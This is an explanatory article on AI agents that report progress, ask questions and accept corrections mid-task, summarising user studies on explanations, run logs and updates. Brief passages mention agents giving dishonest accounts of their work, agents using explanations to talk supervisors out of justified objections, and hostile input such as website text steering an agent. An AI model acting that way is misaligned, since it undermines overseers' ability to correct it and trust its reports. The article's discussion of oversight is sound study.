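# AI that works with people during a task: progress reports, mid-task correction and learning from human knowledge

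## What does it mean for an AI system to be interactive while it works?

An interactive AI system takes input from a person while it is working on a task or learning how to do it. It reports what it has done, asks about things it cannot settle alone, and changes course when the person corrects it. Many other AI systems take a goal, carry it out without further contact and report only at the end. Researchers in planning, robotics and machine learning have worked on interactive systems since the late 1950s, under several names.

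For example, an employee in Manchester might ask an AI system to plan and book a work trip to Lisbon, Tuesday to Thursday, for under £900. The system can use flight and hotel websites and pay with a company card.

Suppose an AI system books an employee's work trip without reporting its progress. Twenty minutes later, it returns with a paid itinerary and a page of reasons. It chose the 6 a.m. flight to save £140, a hotel by the airport because it had the best rating for the price, and the non-refundable rate to save another £60. All the reasons are true, but the meetings are in Cascais, a seaside town on the far side of Lisbon. The employee can see from the explanation exactly what went wrong, but too late to change the hotel without losing money.

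Now suppose the same system sends a message after its first search, saying that two flights fit the budget and that hotels are cheap near the airport and expensive in the centre, and asking where the meetings are. The employee answers "Cascais", which they hadn't thought to mention before, and the system drops the airport hotels. Before paying for anything non-refundable, it shows the employee what it is about to book and waits for a reply. Meanwhile, the client moves the last meeting to Friday, so the employee writes that the whole trip has to start a day later, and the system searches again. These exchanges take perhaps five minutes of the employee's time, which the silent system would not have needed.

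A progress report is a message the system sends during the task about its plan, its results so far, its doubts or any departures from its instructions. "Where are the meetings?" is a clarifying question, and the pause before payment is a checkpoint, where a person can verify the work so far. The employee's message about the new dates is an interruption, because the employee started it, and also a correction, because it requires a change of plan. The silent system's page of reasons is a post-task explanation. A human is in the loop whenever a person's input can change what the system does before the task or the learning is finished.

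### Agents, policies and plans

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for example by using software tools or moving a robot. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose its next action in a given situation. When the booking agent has found a cheap hotel but does not know where the meeting is, its policy determines whether it pays for the room or asks a question.

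Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that senses its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward after each action. From this experience, it looks for policies that will collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that sets these rewards, and it stands for the goal. For example, a developer might give a booking agent one point for every pound left in the budget and fifty for a hotel with more than four stars. Training on that score should make the agent good at finding cheap, well-rated hotels, but it will not take the distance to Cascais into account, because distance doesn't affect the score.

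Planning means working out a sequence of actions for a particular case. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, follow the AI pioneer Allen Newell in defining a problem as a set of initial states, goal states and constraints on the path between them. A solution is any path from an initial state to a goal state that breaks no constraint. Here the initial state is an employee in Manchester with nothing booked, the goal state is a complete set of bookings that gets the employee to the meetings, and the £900 limit is a constraint.

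The textbook planner receives all of this in full before it starts. *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support* (Kambhampati and Talamadupula, 2015) lists the assumptions behind that approach: complete descriptions of the available actions, fully specified preferences, a world whose objects are all known up front, and one round of planning. People violate most of these assumptions because they hold part of the relevant knowledge, are often unsure of their own preferences, and keep revising. The Lisbon trip violates them in two ways, since the employee left out the meeting place and the client then changed the dates.

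### When the input comes, and what it changes

A person can give input before, during or after a task. Before the trip, the employee can only guess which details will matter, and by the time the trip is over, the money has been spent. During the task, the employee can respond to what the system has found, such as the gap in price between the airport and the centre, while it can still affect this trip.

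The same division applies to learning. *Encoding Intelligent Agents for Uncertain, Unknown, and Dynamic Tasks* (Crandall, Goodrich and Lin, 2009) breaks the process into five steps: configure the system, plan, act, observe the outcome, and update. In conventional machine learning, the designer makes the important choices, including the rewards, in the first step, and the other four steps depend on them. If the agent fails to learn, the designer adjusts the settings and starts again. In the interactive version, the user can take part in any step, for instance by examining a plan before the agent commits to it, so an early configuration mistake does less harm.

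It matters whether people give input while a model is being trained or while it is doing a task. People paid to rate a language model's answers during training give their input long before any user asks the model to arrange a trip to Lisbon.

Some input applies only to the current task, while other input should also change what the agent does later. "Take the ten o'clock flight instead" alters one plan, but "Never book me a flight before eight" should alter every later trip as well, so the agent needs either a stored record to consult next time or a change to the policy itself. People seldom make clear whether they mean only the current task. An employee who writes "6 a.m. is too early" might be talking about Tuesday's trip or every trip.

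| Time of the input | Changes this trip | Changes later trips |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | "Keep it under £900" | A standing preference for aisle seats, saved in the settings |
| During the task | "The last meeting has moved to Friday" | "From now on, ask me before you pay for anything non-refundable" |
| After the task | A cancellation, if the terms allow one | A poor rating that the developer uses in further training |

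### High-level input

Some input applies to a single item or action, such as a label that marks one photograph as a cat or a key press that moves a robot arm a centimetre to the left. High-level input (goals, constraints, advice or concepts) covers many situations at once. The employee might add a goal, such as seeing a second client while in Portugal, or teach the agent a concept, such as a "client day", when the employee must be on site and presentable by nine. That definition then affects the choice of flight, hotel and taxi.

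Constraints and advice sound alike in ordinary speech, and an agent that confuses them can do damage. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2017) point out that an unsound constraint can rule out the best policy, whereas advice is only a recommendation. An agent that treats "direct flights only" as a constraint will find nothing on a day when the direct flights are full, but if it treats the phrase as advice, it can offer a connecting flight.

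High-level input saves the person effort, but the machine then has to turn a general sentence into particular actions. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example from the card game Hearts. A human beginner can follow the advice to avoid taking tricks that contain hearts. Jack Mostow's program BAR took a logical version of that advice and had to transform it into something a problem solver could use during play, a step that researchers call operationalization.

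### From the advice taker to Rosie

John McCarthy presented the first well-known design of this sort, the advice taker, at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and published it the following year in "Programs with Common Sense". McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative sentences as well as imperative ones. For example, a user could give the imperative "Book the hotel in Cascais", or give the declarative "The meetings are in Cascais" and leave the program to work out what follows for the hotel. Laird, Gluck and colleagues note that the advice concerned tasks the program already had, and that nobody could use it to teach an entirely new one.

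A second line of work began with conversation. Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the term "mixed-initiative" to Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students in which either side could raise a question. Researchers have never agreed on a definition since. Marti Hearst, introducing *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, defined it as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. Choosing that time is the hard part, and Horvitz proposed a decision rule for it that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of acting, asking and doing nothing.

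Planning researchers took up the idea in earnest in the 1990s. Ferguson and Allen (1999) demonstrated TRIPS, a planning assistant for transport logistics that worked with its user through speech and graphical displays. According to Kambhampati and Talamadupula, some of the interest in such systems arose because planners were slow and people had to help them search. Planners later became much faster, but they still could not compute preferences that nobody had specified, and interest in human involvement revived.

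In machine learning, the corresponding field is called interactive machine learning. Ware and colleagues (2001), in *Interactive machine learning: letting users build classifiers*, used the name for tools that let people build classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) themselves. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, brought it into the study of human-computer interaction with a program called Crayons. To make software that can pick out a hand in a camera image, a user paints a few strokes on the skin and a few on the background. Crayons trains a classifier on those strokes and shows how it classifies the whole image. In the paper's worked example, the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background, so the user painted more skin there. The next classifier caught most of the hand but also some of the background, and another round of painting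 corrected that.

Such a loop has to be fast. Classical machine learning could let training run for days, but someone holding a paintbrush will not wait that long. Amershi and colleagues therefore define the field as one in which the model changes right after the input, in one particular respect, and by a small amount. In the university course *Interactive Machine Learning*, Knox adds that the person must give the input on purpose, as a teacher. That would exclude a shop's website that adjusts its recommendations to what customers happen to click.

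The Crayons user can correct the classifier as often as necessary, but cannot teach it to do anything other than sort pixels. In interactive task learning, which Laird, Gluck and colleagues set out as a research programme in 2017, the system has to learn the task itself from a human instructor, including the goal, the permitted actions and the signs of failure. It learns while attempting the task, and asks when an instruction is ambiguous or a term is new. Since instructors have limited patience, it should learn something from every exchange and skip questions with obvious answers. Laird, Gluck and colleagues doubted that deep learning or reinforcement learning could be the core of such a system, because both needed so much training data. That judgement is now dated, since agents built on large language models, which are a product of deep learning, can take on an unfamiliar task from a paragraph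 of plain English.

One example is Rosie, a robotic agent that starts with only a few abilities. It can pick up a block, put it down and move along a hallway, and it has built-in categories for colour, size, shape and the alignment of objects. When Rosie hears an unfamiliar word, it starts an exchange with the instructor. If the instructor tells it to pick up the red block before it has learned "red", Rosie asks to see some red things and learns from them which part of the colour spectrum the word covers. If the instructor tells it to store the box in the pantry and it has no task for "store", the instructor teaches it one, and both can use the word from then on.

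An instructor can teach a learner like Rosie by describing the goal and letting it search for a way to get there, or by dictating the steps. Laird, Mohan and colleagues illustrate the second method with a four-layer key lime cake. Few people could define the finished cake precisely enough for a machine to search for a way to make it, but most can follow a recipe.

### Why this is an alignment question

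AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, which may differ from what they wrote down. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that when two agents foreign to each other work towards a common purpose without fully communicating it, one must expect unsatisfactory results. The danger is greatest when a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in before it has finished. People had then better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

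Wiener's warning implies that people must either state the purpose perfectly or keep the ability to interfere. Perfect statements are hard even for careful people to make. The employee knew where the meetings were but did not think to say so, and nobody knew that the client would change the dates. In *Task Instruction*, Shah, Gluck and colleagues imagine a robot that has learned to clean a window and finds a spot that the sponge will not remove. It reports that the spot is probably paint and needs another tool, and the teacher shows it how to use a razor blade. The teacher had not known about the paint, so earlier instructions could have covered it only by luck. Shah and colleagues conclude that a teacher's intention can itself change as the two work together. One mathematical approach, the assistance game, allows for incomplete instructions by treating the person's goal as something the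 machine does not fully know.

Input during the work can repair an incomplete goal, but so can fuller instructions, and refundable tickets also help. Such input fails if the person does not notice the problem or if the agent pays before anyone can object. Accepting corrections is also risky, because some are wrong and some are hostile. Crandall and colleagues warn that an interactive learner must tolerate mistaken feedback. Laird, Gluck and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public deliberately manipulated, and expect people to try to teach such systems offensive or dangerous tasks. An agent with a company card should accept new dates from the employee but not from text on a hotel's website.

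## What can an explanation given after the task achieve?

The page of reasons for the Lisbon booking came too late to save the money spent on the hotel, but after reading it, the employee would know to mention Cascais next time. The company might also notice that its agent pays for non-refundable rooms without asking, and change that setting before the next employee travels.

### Decisions, policies and long runs

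The simplest post-task explanation covers a single decision, such as the choice of the 6 a.m. flight, and researchers call it a local explanation. It helps with an audit because a manager can check the stated reason against the available fares and the company's travel rules. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) contrasts local explanations with global ones, which convey an agent's policy as a whole.

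A developer who is debugging the agent usually needs a global explanation. A hotel by the airport is a sensible choice for many trips, so one such booking is little evidence of a fault. The developer can see the fault only by looking across many trips, where the agent keeps choosing cheap, well-rated hotels regardless of where the traveller has to be.

After a long run, such as one overnight, the person reviewing the agent's work has to find the few steps that shaped the result among hundreds of searches, calculations and files. With a readable record, that person can trace a mistake to its source and reuse the sound steps on a similar task.

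All of these explanations can teach a person how the agent behaves, but the lesson applies to the next task. An explanation cannot cancel a non-refundable booking, give back the hours an agent spent on the wrong problem, or supply a fact the agent lacked when it made its choice.

### Model reconciliation

People often want an explanation because an agent has done something they did not expect. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed treating this surprise as a difference between two models of the task, and called the process of reducing that difference "model reconciliation". Each model lists the available actions, with the conditions each one needs, the effects it has and the resources it uses. The agent plans with its own model, while the person uses another to predict what a sensible agent would do and is puzzled when the agent does something else.

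In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) define an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model, all drawn from the agent's model, that reduces how much worse the agent's plan looks than the one the person expected. This difference is the cost of the agent's plan minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan, both calculated in the person's model. An explanation is complete if it reduces the difference to zero, and a minimal complete explanation does so with the fewest changes.

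Suppose the employee wonders why the agent chose the 6 a.m. flight over the 10 a.m. one. The employee believes both cost £110, and knows the early one also requires a £30 taxi because no trains run at that hour. The agent's model contains two facts the employee doesn't know: the later flight costs £250, and its airline charges £20 for a cabin bag.

| What the employee knows | Cost of the 6 a.m. plan | Cost of the 10 a.m. plan | How much worse the agent's plan looks |
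|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | £140 | £110 | £30 |
| The bag fee | £140 | £130 | £10 |
| The true fare | £140 | £250 | £0 |

The bag fee counts as an explanation because it narrows the gap, but the later flight still looks better. The fare alone closes the gap. Giving the employee both facts would also work, but the minimal complete explanation is the single sentence "The ten o'clock flight costs £250."

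*Human-AI Symbiosis*, a survey by Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021), describes two ways an agent can deal with a mismatch between its behaviour and what a person expects. It can behave as the person expects, or it can change the expectation by explaining itself. Booking the ten o'clock flight would have needed no explanation, but it would have cost £130 more. Once the agent has bought the cheaper ticket, it can only explain its choice.

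The method suits the flight because the agent knew more about fares than the employee did. It doesn't suit the hotel, because every change in the explanation has to come from the agent's model, which doesn't include Cascais. The agent can correctly explain that airport hotels are cheap, and the employee may agree that the choice was reasonable for someone who did not know where the meetings were, but the agent's model is the one that needs to change. The 2019 definition also excludes differences over the starting state and the goal, so it covers a disagreement about fares but not one about what the trip is for.

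### Spreading the explanation over the task

This definition doesn't specify when the person should hear the explanation. According to Zakershahrak and colleagues, earlier work often assumed that the agent would give the whole explanation before starting the task. That can be a lot to take in, so they proposed online explanation generation, in which the agent gives each part of the explanation during the task, before the action that needs it. In their example, a voice assistant knows that a man called Mark has run out of coffee beans, has an early meeting and cannot use his car. The assistant mentions the beans when he is about to make coffee, the meeting when he is about to cook breakfast, and the car when he needs to call a taxi, rather than telling him everything when he wakes up.

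The parts can interfere with one another. A fact that makes the next action look sensible might make an earlier one look foolish, and Mark would then doubt a step he had already accepted. The strictest of the paper's three methods therefore checks after each part that the whole plan so far still matches what the person would expect. A looser one checks only the next action, assuming that a busy person will not look back. The third allows for several equally good plans and requires only that the agent's actions so far match the beginning of one of them. In ten simulated planning problems, the parts contained between 1 and 1.7 changes on average, while the full explanations contained between three and six. The practical version of the strictest method still has to work out all the parts in advance, so it would have to work them out again if the plan changed unexpectedly.

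To test the methods on people, the researchers recruited 150 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker supervised a simulated Mars rover and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. The researchers had inserted two random actions among them. They had also left facts out of the instructions, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera, so that some correct actions would look odd without an explanation. While supervising the rover, the workers also worked on three spatial puzzles. One group received the full explanation at once, another received it in parts at arbitrary points, and the other three each used one of the online methods.

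The researchers kept 94 responses after removing those from workers who had failed to identify the planted actions. Workers given online explanations judged 85% to 87% of the actions correctly, compared with 80% for those given the full explanation and 75% for those given the arbitrary split. They also questioned fewer actions, about five each compared with 7.3 and 8.8 in the other two groups, and reported a lower workload. The three online methods did not differ significantly from one another.

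The arbitrary split is the most informative comparison because it did worse than the full explanation, so smaller pieces helped only if they arrived when the worker needed them. But only two actions were actually questionable, so most of the actions that workers questioned were false alarms, and the online explanations mainly helped people stop doubting a rover that was right. An agent with a wrong model, like the one that booked the airport hotel, could use the same technique to talk a supervisor out of a justified objection. The experiment also had no group that heard the explanation afterwards, so its results can't show how much people lose by waiting until the end.

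### Letting the person ask the questions

Most explanations of learned policies answer a question that the developer chose, but ASQ-IT lets the user choose the question. Amitai and colleagues built it for agents trained by reinforcement learning and tested it on one that drives a car on a simulated motorway. The user describes a situation with drop-down menus, for example that the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. The program translates this into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It then searches recorded driving for stretches that satisfy the formula and plays them as video clips. The clips show what the agent does, but the user has to work out why.

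The first study checked whether people without training in logic could use the menus. Forty people took part, and the researchers excluded two. Participants matched queries to clips and to written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They beat chance on every question, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the menu that constrains what happens in the middle of a clip. Participants rated the system as effective but were neutral about its efficiency.

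The second study gave 13 graduate students a faulty driver to debug. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Eight students searched for the trigger with ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out important moments by algorithm and plays them in a fixed order. Both groups first guessed the trigger from two sample videos, then tested the guess with their system. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users had identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users.

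These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. The HIGHLIGHTS group also began with better guesses, so it had less room to improve, and one of the researchers sat with every participant. The students' behaviour is more informative. Those with ASQ-IT could ask for clips that could disprove their guesses, such as the car beside another vehicle in a different lane. Those with HIGHLIGHTS had to wait for such a clip to appear, and three of the five replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one.

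A much larger study found no such benefit from interaction. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran experiments on three prediction tasks, with 1,296 participants in each. In two tasks, participants used data about criminal defendants to predict whether a person would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release. In the third, they predicted a person's profession from a short biography. A static explanation highlighted the features that mattered most to the AI's prediction. With an interactive explanation, participants could change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see how the prediction changed.

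People were no more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones in any of the tasks, and no better at rejecting the AI's wrong predictions. In the two tasks about defendants, they found the AI's help more useful when the explanations were interactive. Participants in the interactive conditions spent 12 minutes on the study, while the others spent 7. In one of the defendant tasks, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name race and sex among the features that had influenced them most. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tool reinforced biases people already had.

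That study does not test post-task explanation directly, because participants saw the explanations with each prediction, before they decided. But it suggests that interaction helps when people have a question about the agent itself. The students debugging the car had such a question and could use the clips to answer it. Liu's participants wanted to know whether a defendant would reoffend, and moving a slider showed them only how the AI weighed age. Similarly, if the agent can show only how it ranked hotels, an employee reviewing the Lisbon booking also needs a map.

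### Reading the record of a long run

An agent built on a large language model typically leaves the user with a written prompt, a list of completed steps and a set of finished files. Trace2Flow also provides a diagram, which a language model reconstructs from the log of the completed run. Each box is an operation, and each arrow shows where an operation's output went. The user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, change a setting and run that step again.

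*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the diagram with 20 people who used AI agents at least weekly. Each participant watched replays of office tasks that an agent had done badly, sometimes with the diagram and sometimes with only the chat and the output, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. With the diagram, they also remembered more of the agent's steps and answered more questions about the process correctly.

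| Error in the run | Right verdicts with chat only | Right verdicts with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt mixed up the articles for Slack and the articles for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

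The diagram helped most with errors that changed its shape. One participant noticed the missing sheet because the diagram had two branches where there should have been three. A fictional town doesn't change the shape, because the agent took the right steps but was wrong about the geography. The airport hotel would be just as hard to spot, because a search, a comparison and a payment make a normal diagram.

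How people used the evidence also mattered. Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 session out of 10. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the output was correct. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 sessions out of 23. In the two sessions where someone looked only at the diagram, neither verdict was right.

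Every replay contained an error, so "the agent failed" was always the correct answer. The study therefore cannot show whether the diagram also makes people suspicious of good work. It also does not show how much extra time the diagram takes, because Wu and colleagues timed only a follow-up task, in which participants adapted the old job to a new case. Participants could edit the diagram in one condition and write a new prompt, while looking at the old one, in the other. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with the prompt, and the average times were 6 minutes 12 seconds and 5 minutes 24 seconds respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nine participants preferred to reuse the diagram, six preferred the prompt, and five said it depended on the job.

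Office tasks like these have about a dozen steps, but research agents can run for many hours. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who use such agents. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One had found by accident that an experiment used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another had caught a single wrong line of code that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because the result looked odd to an expert.

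Atlas presents such a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it put off and which it ruled out, along with the reasons it recorded. The user can also arrange the papers, hypotheses and experiments from the run in six ways, including a table and a timeline, and trace any of them back to the step that produced it.

Fourteen researchers each supplied two questions from their own work, and an agent spent about 84 minutes on each question. The average run produced 170 items, most of them papers. Each participant then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer, with a limit of about 20 minutes for each. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The median workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0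 without it.

The chat in the ordinary workspace also listed the directions the agent had put off or ruled out, but participants struggled to find them there. Arranging the same information differently made people feel they understood the run better. It is less certain that they really did, because the study measured ratings and did not count the errors people found. The study also cannot show whether Atlas makes a review faster, because the time limit was fixed.

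Six of the participants then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but then saw in the tree that the agent had never managed to retrieve the dataset. This is a single case, but a busy person would have read the summary rather than the tree.

### The case for waiting until the end

An explanation given after the task has the advantage of not interrupting anyone. A researcher who starts a run in the evening does not want a question at three in the morning, and an employee who delegates a booking may be in meetings all day. People already seem to work this way. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, which found that software developers did little real-time monitoring of their coding agents and relied more on reviewing the work afterwards.

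An account written at the end can also cover the whole run. Halfway through, neither the agent nor the person knows which choices will matter, so a message may dwell on a problem that disappears an hour later. Afterwards, the agent can leave out the dead ends that taught it nothing and point to the decision that shaped the result. But dead ends can be useful too, and eight of the Atlas participants treated the directions the agent had dropped as a list of things to try next.

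Finally, people can check the account against what happened. The claim that a hotel is convenient for an employee's meetings is a prediction at the time of booking, but later the employee's taxi receipts can show that it was wrong. This check matters because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong or even dishonest.

These advantages matter most when mistakes are easy to undo. If an agent drafts a report overnight and misreads the brief, the person loses a night but can ask for another draft. Waiting until the end is a poor choice when the agent is about to spend money, delete files or write to a client, or when an early mistake will spoil everything that follows. Even people who liked reviewing finished runs in Atlas wanted to step in sooner. One asked for checkpoints before important decisions, and another wanted to use the tree to find where to rewind the run.

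## What should a progress report say, and can it be trusted?

To step in before an agent finishes a task, a person has to know what it is doing, and they usually find out from the agent's own messages. A good progress report contains enough for the person to notice a mistake and is short enough to read. If a booking agent sends an employee only "Working on it", the employee learns just that the request arrived, but forwarding every search, price and web page would give them far more than anyone will read between meetings.

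### The contents of a report

Suppose the agent has compared flights and hotels for Lisbon but has not yet paid for anything. It might send this message:

> The 6 a.m. flight costs £110 and the 10 a.m. one costs £250, so I plan to book the early one. Hotels near the airport start at £70 a night. I don't have an address for your meetings, so I've assumed they're in Lisbon itself. The cheapest flight home leaves at 12.40 a.m. on Friday, but you asked to be back on Thursday. Next I'll choose a hotel and show it to you before I pay.

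The message contains a plan, results so far, a doubt, a departure from the instructions and the next step. The prices let the employee decide whether a later start is worth the extra money. The doubt about the address prompts the employee to answer "Cascais", and the last sentence shows that there is still time to do so.

Departures from instructions need particular care in a progress report because they can be hard to spot in a finished result. An itinerary with a flight at 12.40 a.m. on Friday looks complete, and someone glancing at it might think the flight leaves on Thursday night.

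In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what people need to know about an agent they supervise. They based it on situation awareness, which in human factors research means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model has three levels: what the agent is doing, why it is doing it, and what it expects to happen, including how sure it is.

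| Level | Message about the Lisbon hotel | Mistake the employee could catch |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is doing | "I'm comparing hotels near the airport." | The agent is searching in the wrong place |
| Why | "They have the best ratings for the price, and I've assumed your meetings are in Lisbon." | The assumption is false |
| What it expects | "The taxi to your meetings should take about 15 minutes." | The drive to Cascais takes much longer |

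A busy employee might not question a search near the airport, since many business travellers stay there. The assumption and the predicted taxi ride are harder to overlook because they contradict something the employee knows. But the model has no separate category for deviations from instructions. The agent could mention the Friday flight as an action, a reason or a prediction, and a reader could miss it in any of them, so it is safer to report deviations on a separate line.

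*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) argues that an agent should also report what it does not know, what it has assumed and which sources it relies on. An unverified assumption can carry over into later steps. If the agent wrongly assumes the meetings are in Lisbon, it will also get the taxi and the travel time to the airport wrong. The agent should therefore report assumptions as it makes them, before other choices depend on them.

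When several agents share a task, Jang and Sundar also want the system to explain whether the agents worked independently and how they settled disagreements. People tend to treat agreement among agents as a sign that the answer is right, especially if each agent appears to be a specialist. Suppose one agent finds hotels, another compares prices and a third reviews the booking. All three might approve the airport hotel because they started from the same request, which left out Cascais. A report that they agreed would be true, but it would make the employee more confident than the evidence justified.

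### An experiment with a car assistant

Companies differ widely in how much their agents report. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes three products. The coding tool Cursor worked almost silently and gave details on request, the general-purpose agent Manus narrated each step, and the search service Perplexity previewed its steps but did not show interim results. Companies rarely publish their reasons, so the researchers ran an experiment with a voice assistant for cars.

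Forty-five people from a car company sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and read requests aloud. In the shorter task, the assistant had to find the fastest route to a destination with a stop on the way, such as a McDonald's, which took three steps and 26 seconds. In the longer task, it had to find a contact, look up his address in an email, check the car's battery and add a charging stop, which took six steps and 45 seconds.

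One version of the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning" and stayed silent until it gave a full answer. The other announced a planned step or an interim result every five seconds, aloud and on a screen, and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions finished at the same time.

Each participant completed eight tasks, using both versions for both lengths of task, with and without driving. The driving was simulated on a screen in front of the car, and participants clicked a mouse to correct a steady drift and stay in their lane. They rated the assistant's speed after every task, their workload and experience after every two tasks, and their trust in each version once.

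An effect size is the difference between two conditions relative to how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Rating | Effect size of the updates | Difference in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 | About 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| User experience | 0.54 | Higher on all three parts, most of all on handling risk |
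| Trust | 0.38 | About 0.3 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| Task load | −0.26 | About 4 points lower on a 100-point scale |

The updates made the work seem faster but did not save any time. They also made long waits more bearable. The average speed rating fell from 4.10 for the shorter task to 3.62 for the longer one without updates, but only from 5.19 to 4.97 with them.

The effect on trust is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.60 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The lower task load surprised Kirmayr and colleagues, who had expected several short messages to be more work than one long one. Most of the reduction came from lower frustration, with no clear drop in reported mental effort or time pressure. Driving did not consistently change any of these results.

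The experiment did not test whether the added trust was warranted. The assistant followed a script and completed the requests, and participants knew that the study was about how feedback was delivered, not how well the AI performed. They had no chance to catch a mistake, such as the assistant finding the wrong Mr Bergheim. If there had been one, the updates might have helped people notice it or made the wrong route more convincing.

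There is some reason to worry about the second possibility. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the "labor illusion", in which visible signs of work make people think more highly of a result, whatever its quality. Five-second updates are visible signs of work, so they could have the same effect.

The experiment also lacked a version that filled the silence with phrases such as "One moment". Earlier studies had already found that such phrases make waiting more pleasant, so the researchers left them out to keep the design manageable. They argue that updates with content, such as "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts", are still better because people want evidence that a system has understood them as well as heard them. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the value of the content from the value of hearing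 something.

### When there is too much to read

Each of the car assistant's updates was a sentence or two, and the longest task took 45 seconds. An agent that works for 20 minutes may take hundreds of steps. Kirmayr and colleagues limit their advice to tasks that last from several seconds to a minute, and they expect constant updates over many minutes to overwhelm people.

Jang and Sundar think the agent mode in ChatGPT showed users too many steps to review. It displayed its actions in real time, one small step after another. They argue that the display became a burden and may have made people less inclined to oversee the agent at all. They did not run an experiment, but interviews by Pu and colleagues support the first part of their argument.

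Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, all of whom used agents every day, about waiting between 15 seconds and several minutes for an agent to work. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and sometimes they did. One saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But participants mostly found the running log of the agent's reasoning and actions impossible to follow. One participant who said "I basically trust it" had no technical background and could not judge what the agent was doing.

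Leaving was no better than staying to watch. Eleven of the 12 participants switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media, often for longer than they had meant to. Someone who leaves can also miss the moment when the agent needs an answer. People who stayed could miss things too, and one participant often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

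In response, the researchers built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. Sidecar reads the agent's log as it grows and picks out decisions the agent has made without being asked, along with other directions the user might consider. The user can discuss them there without affecting the run, then move an idea into the main chat. For the Lisbon trip, Sidecar might replace 60 lines about hotel searches with a note that the agent had assumed the meetings were in the city.

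Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar while making a web application or a video. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task during waits and felt more involved in the work. They also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. However, they reported a higher mental workload. They did not mind thinking harder about the task itself, but it took effort to work out how a suggestion related to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestion was several steps ahead.

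Updates slightly reduced the workload in the car but increased it in this study, probably because of what people had to do with the information. Participants in the car could listen to an update and forget it because they didn't have to respond, while Sidecar's users had decisions to consider. A progress report that invites correction will usually require some effort from the reader, so it should focus on choices the reader can still affect.

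The amount of detail could also vary. In interviews after the car experiment, participants wanted frequent updates from a new assistant, shorter ones once it had proved reliable, and more detail again when a request was unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky. Several said the assistant should check with them before contacting people or sending emails, but one was happy for it to choose the faster McDonald's without asking. Many also wanted a way to mute it, for example when they had passengers or were listening to a podcast.

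Those preferences are sensible, but an agent can follow them only if it recognises a difficult case. Kirmayr and colleagues note that language models are still poor at judging their own confidence. An agent that has booked ten easy trips might send its usual two-line summary for the eleventh, even though that trip is harder because it includes meetings in another town. A fixed rule, such as always listing assumptions about places and dates, would make the reports duller but would be safer.

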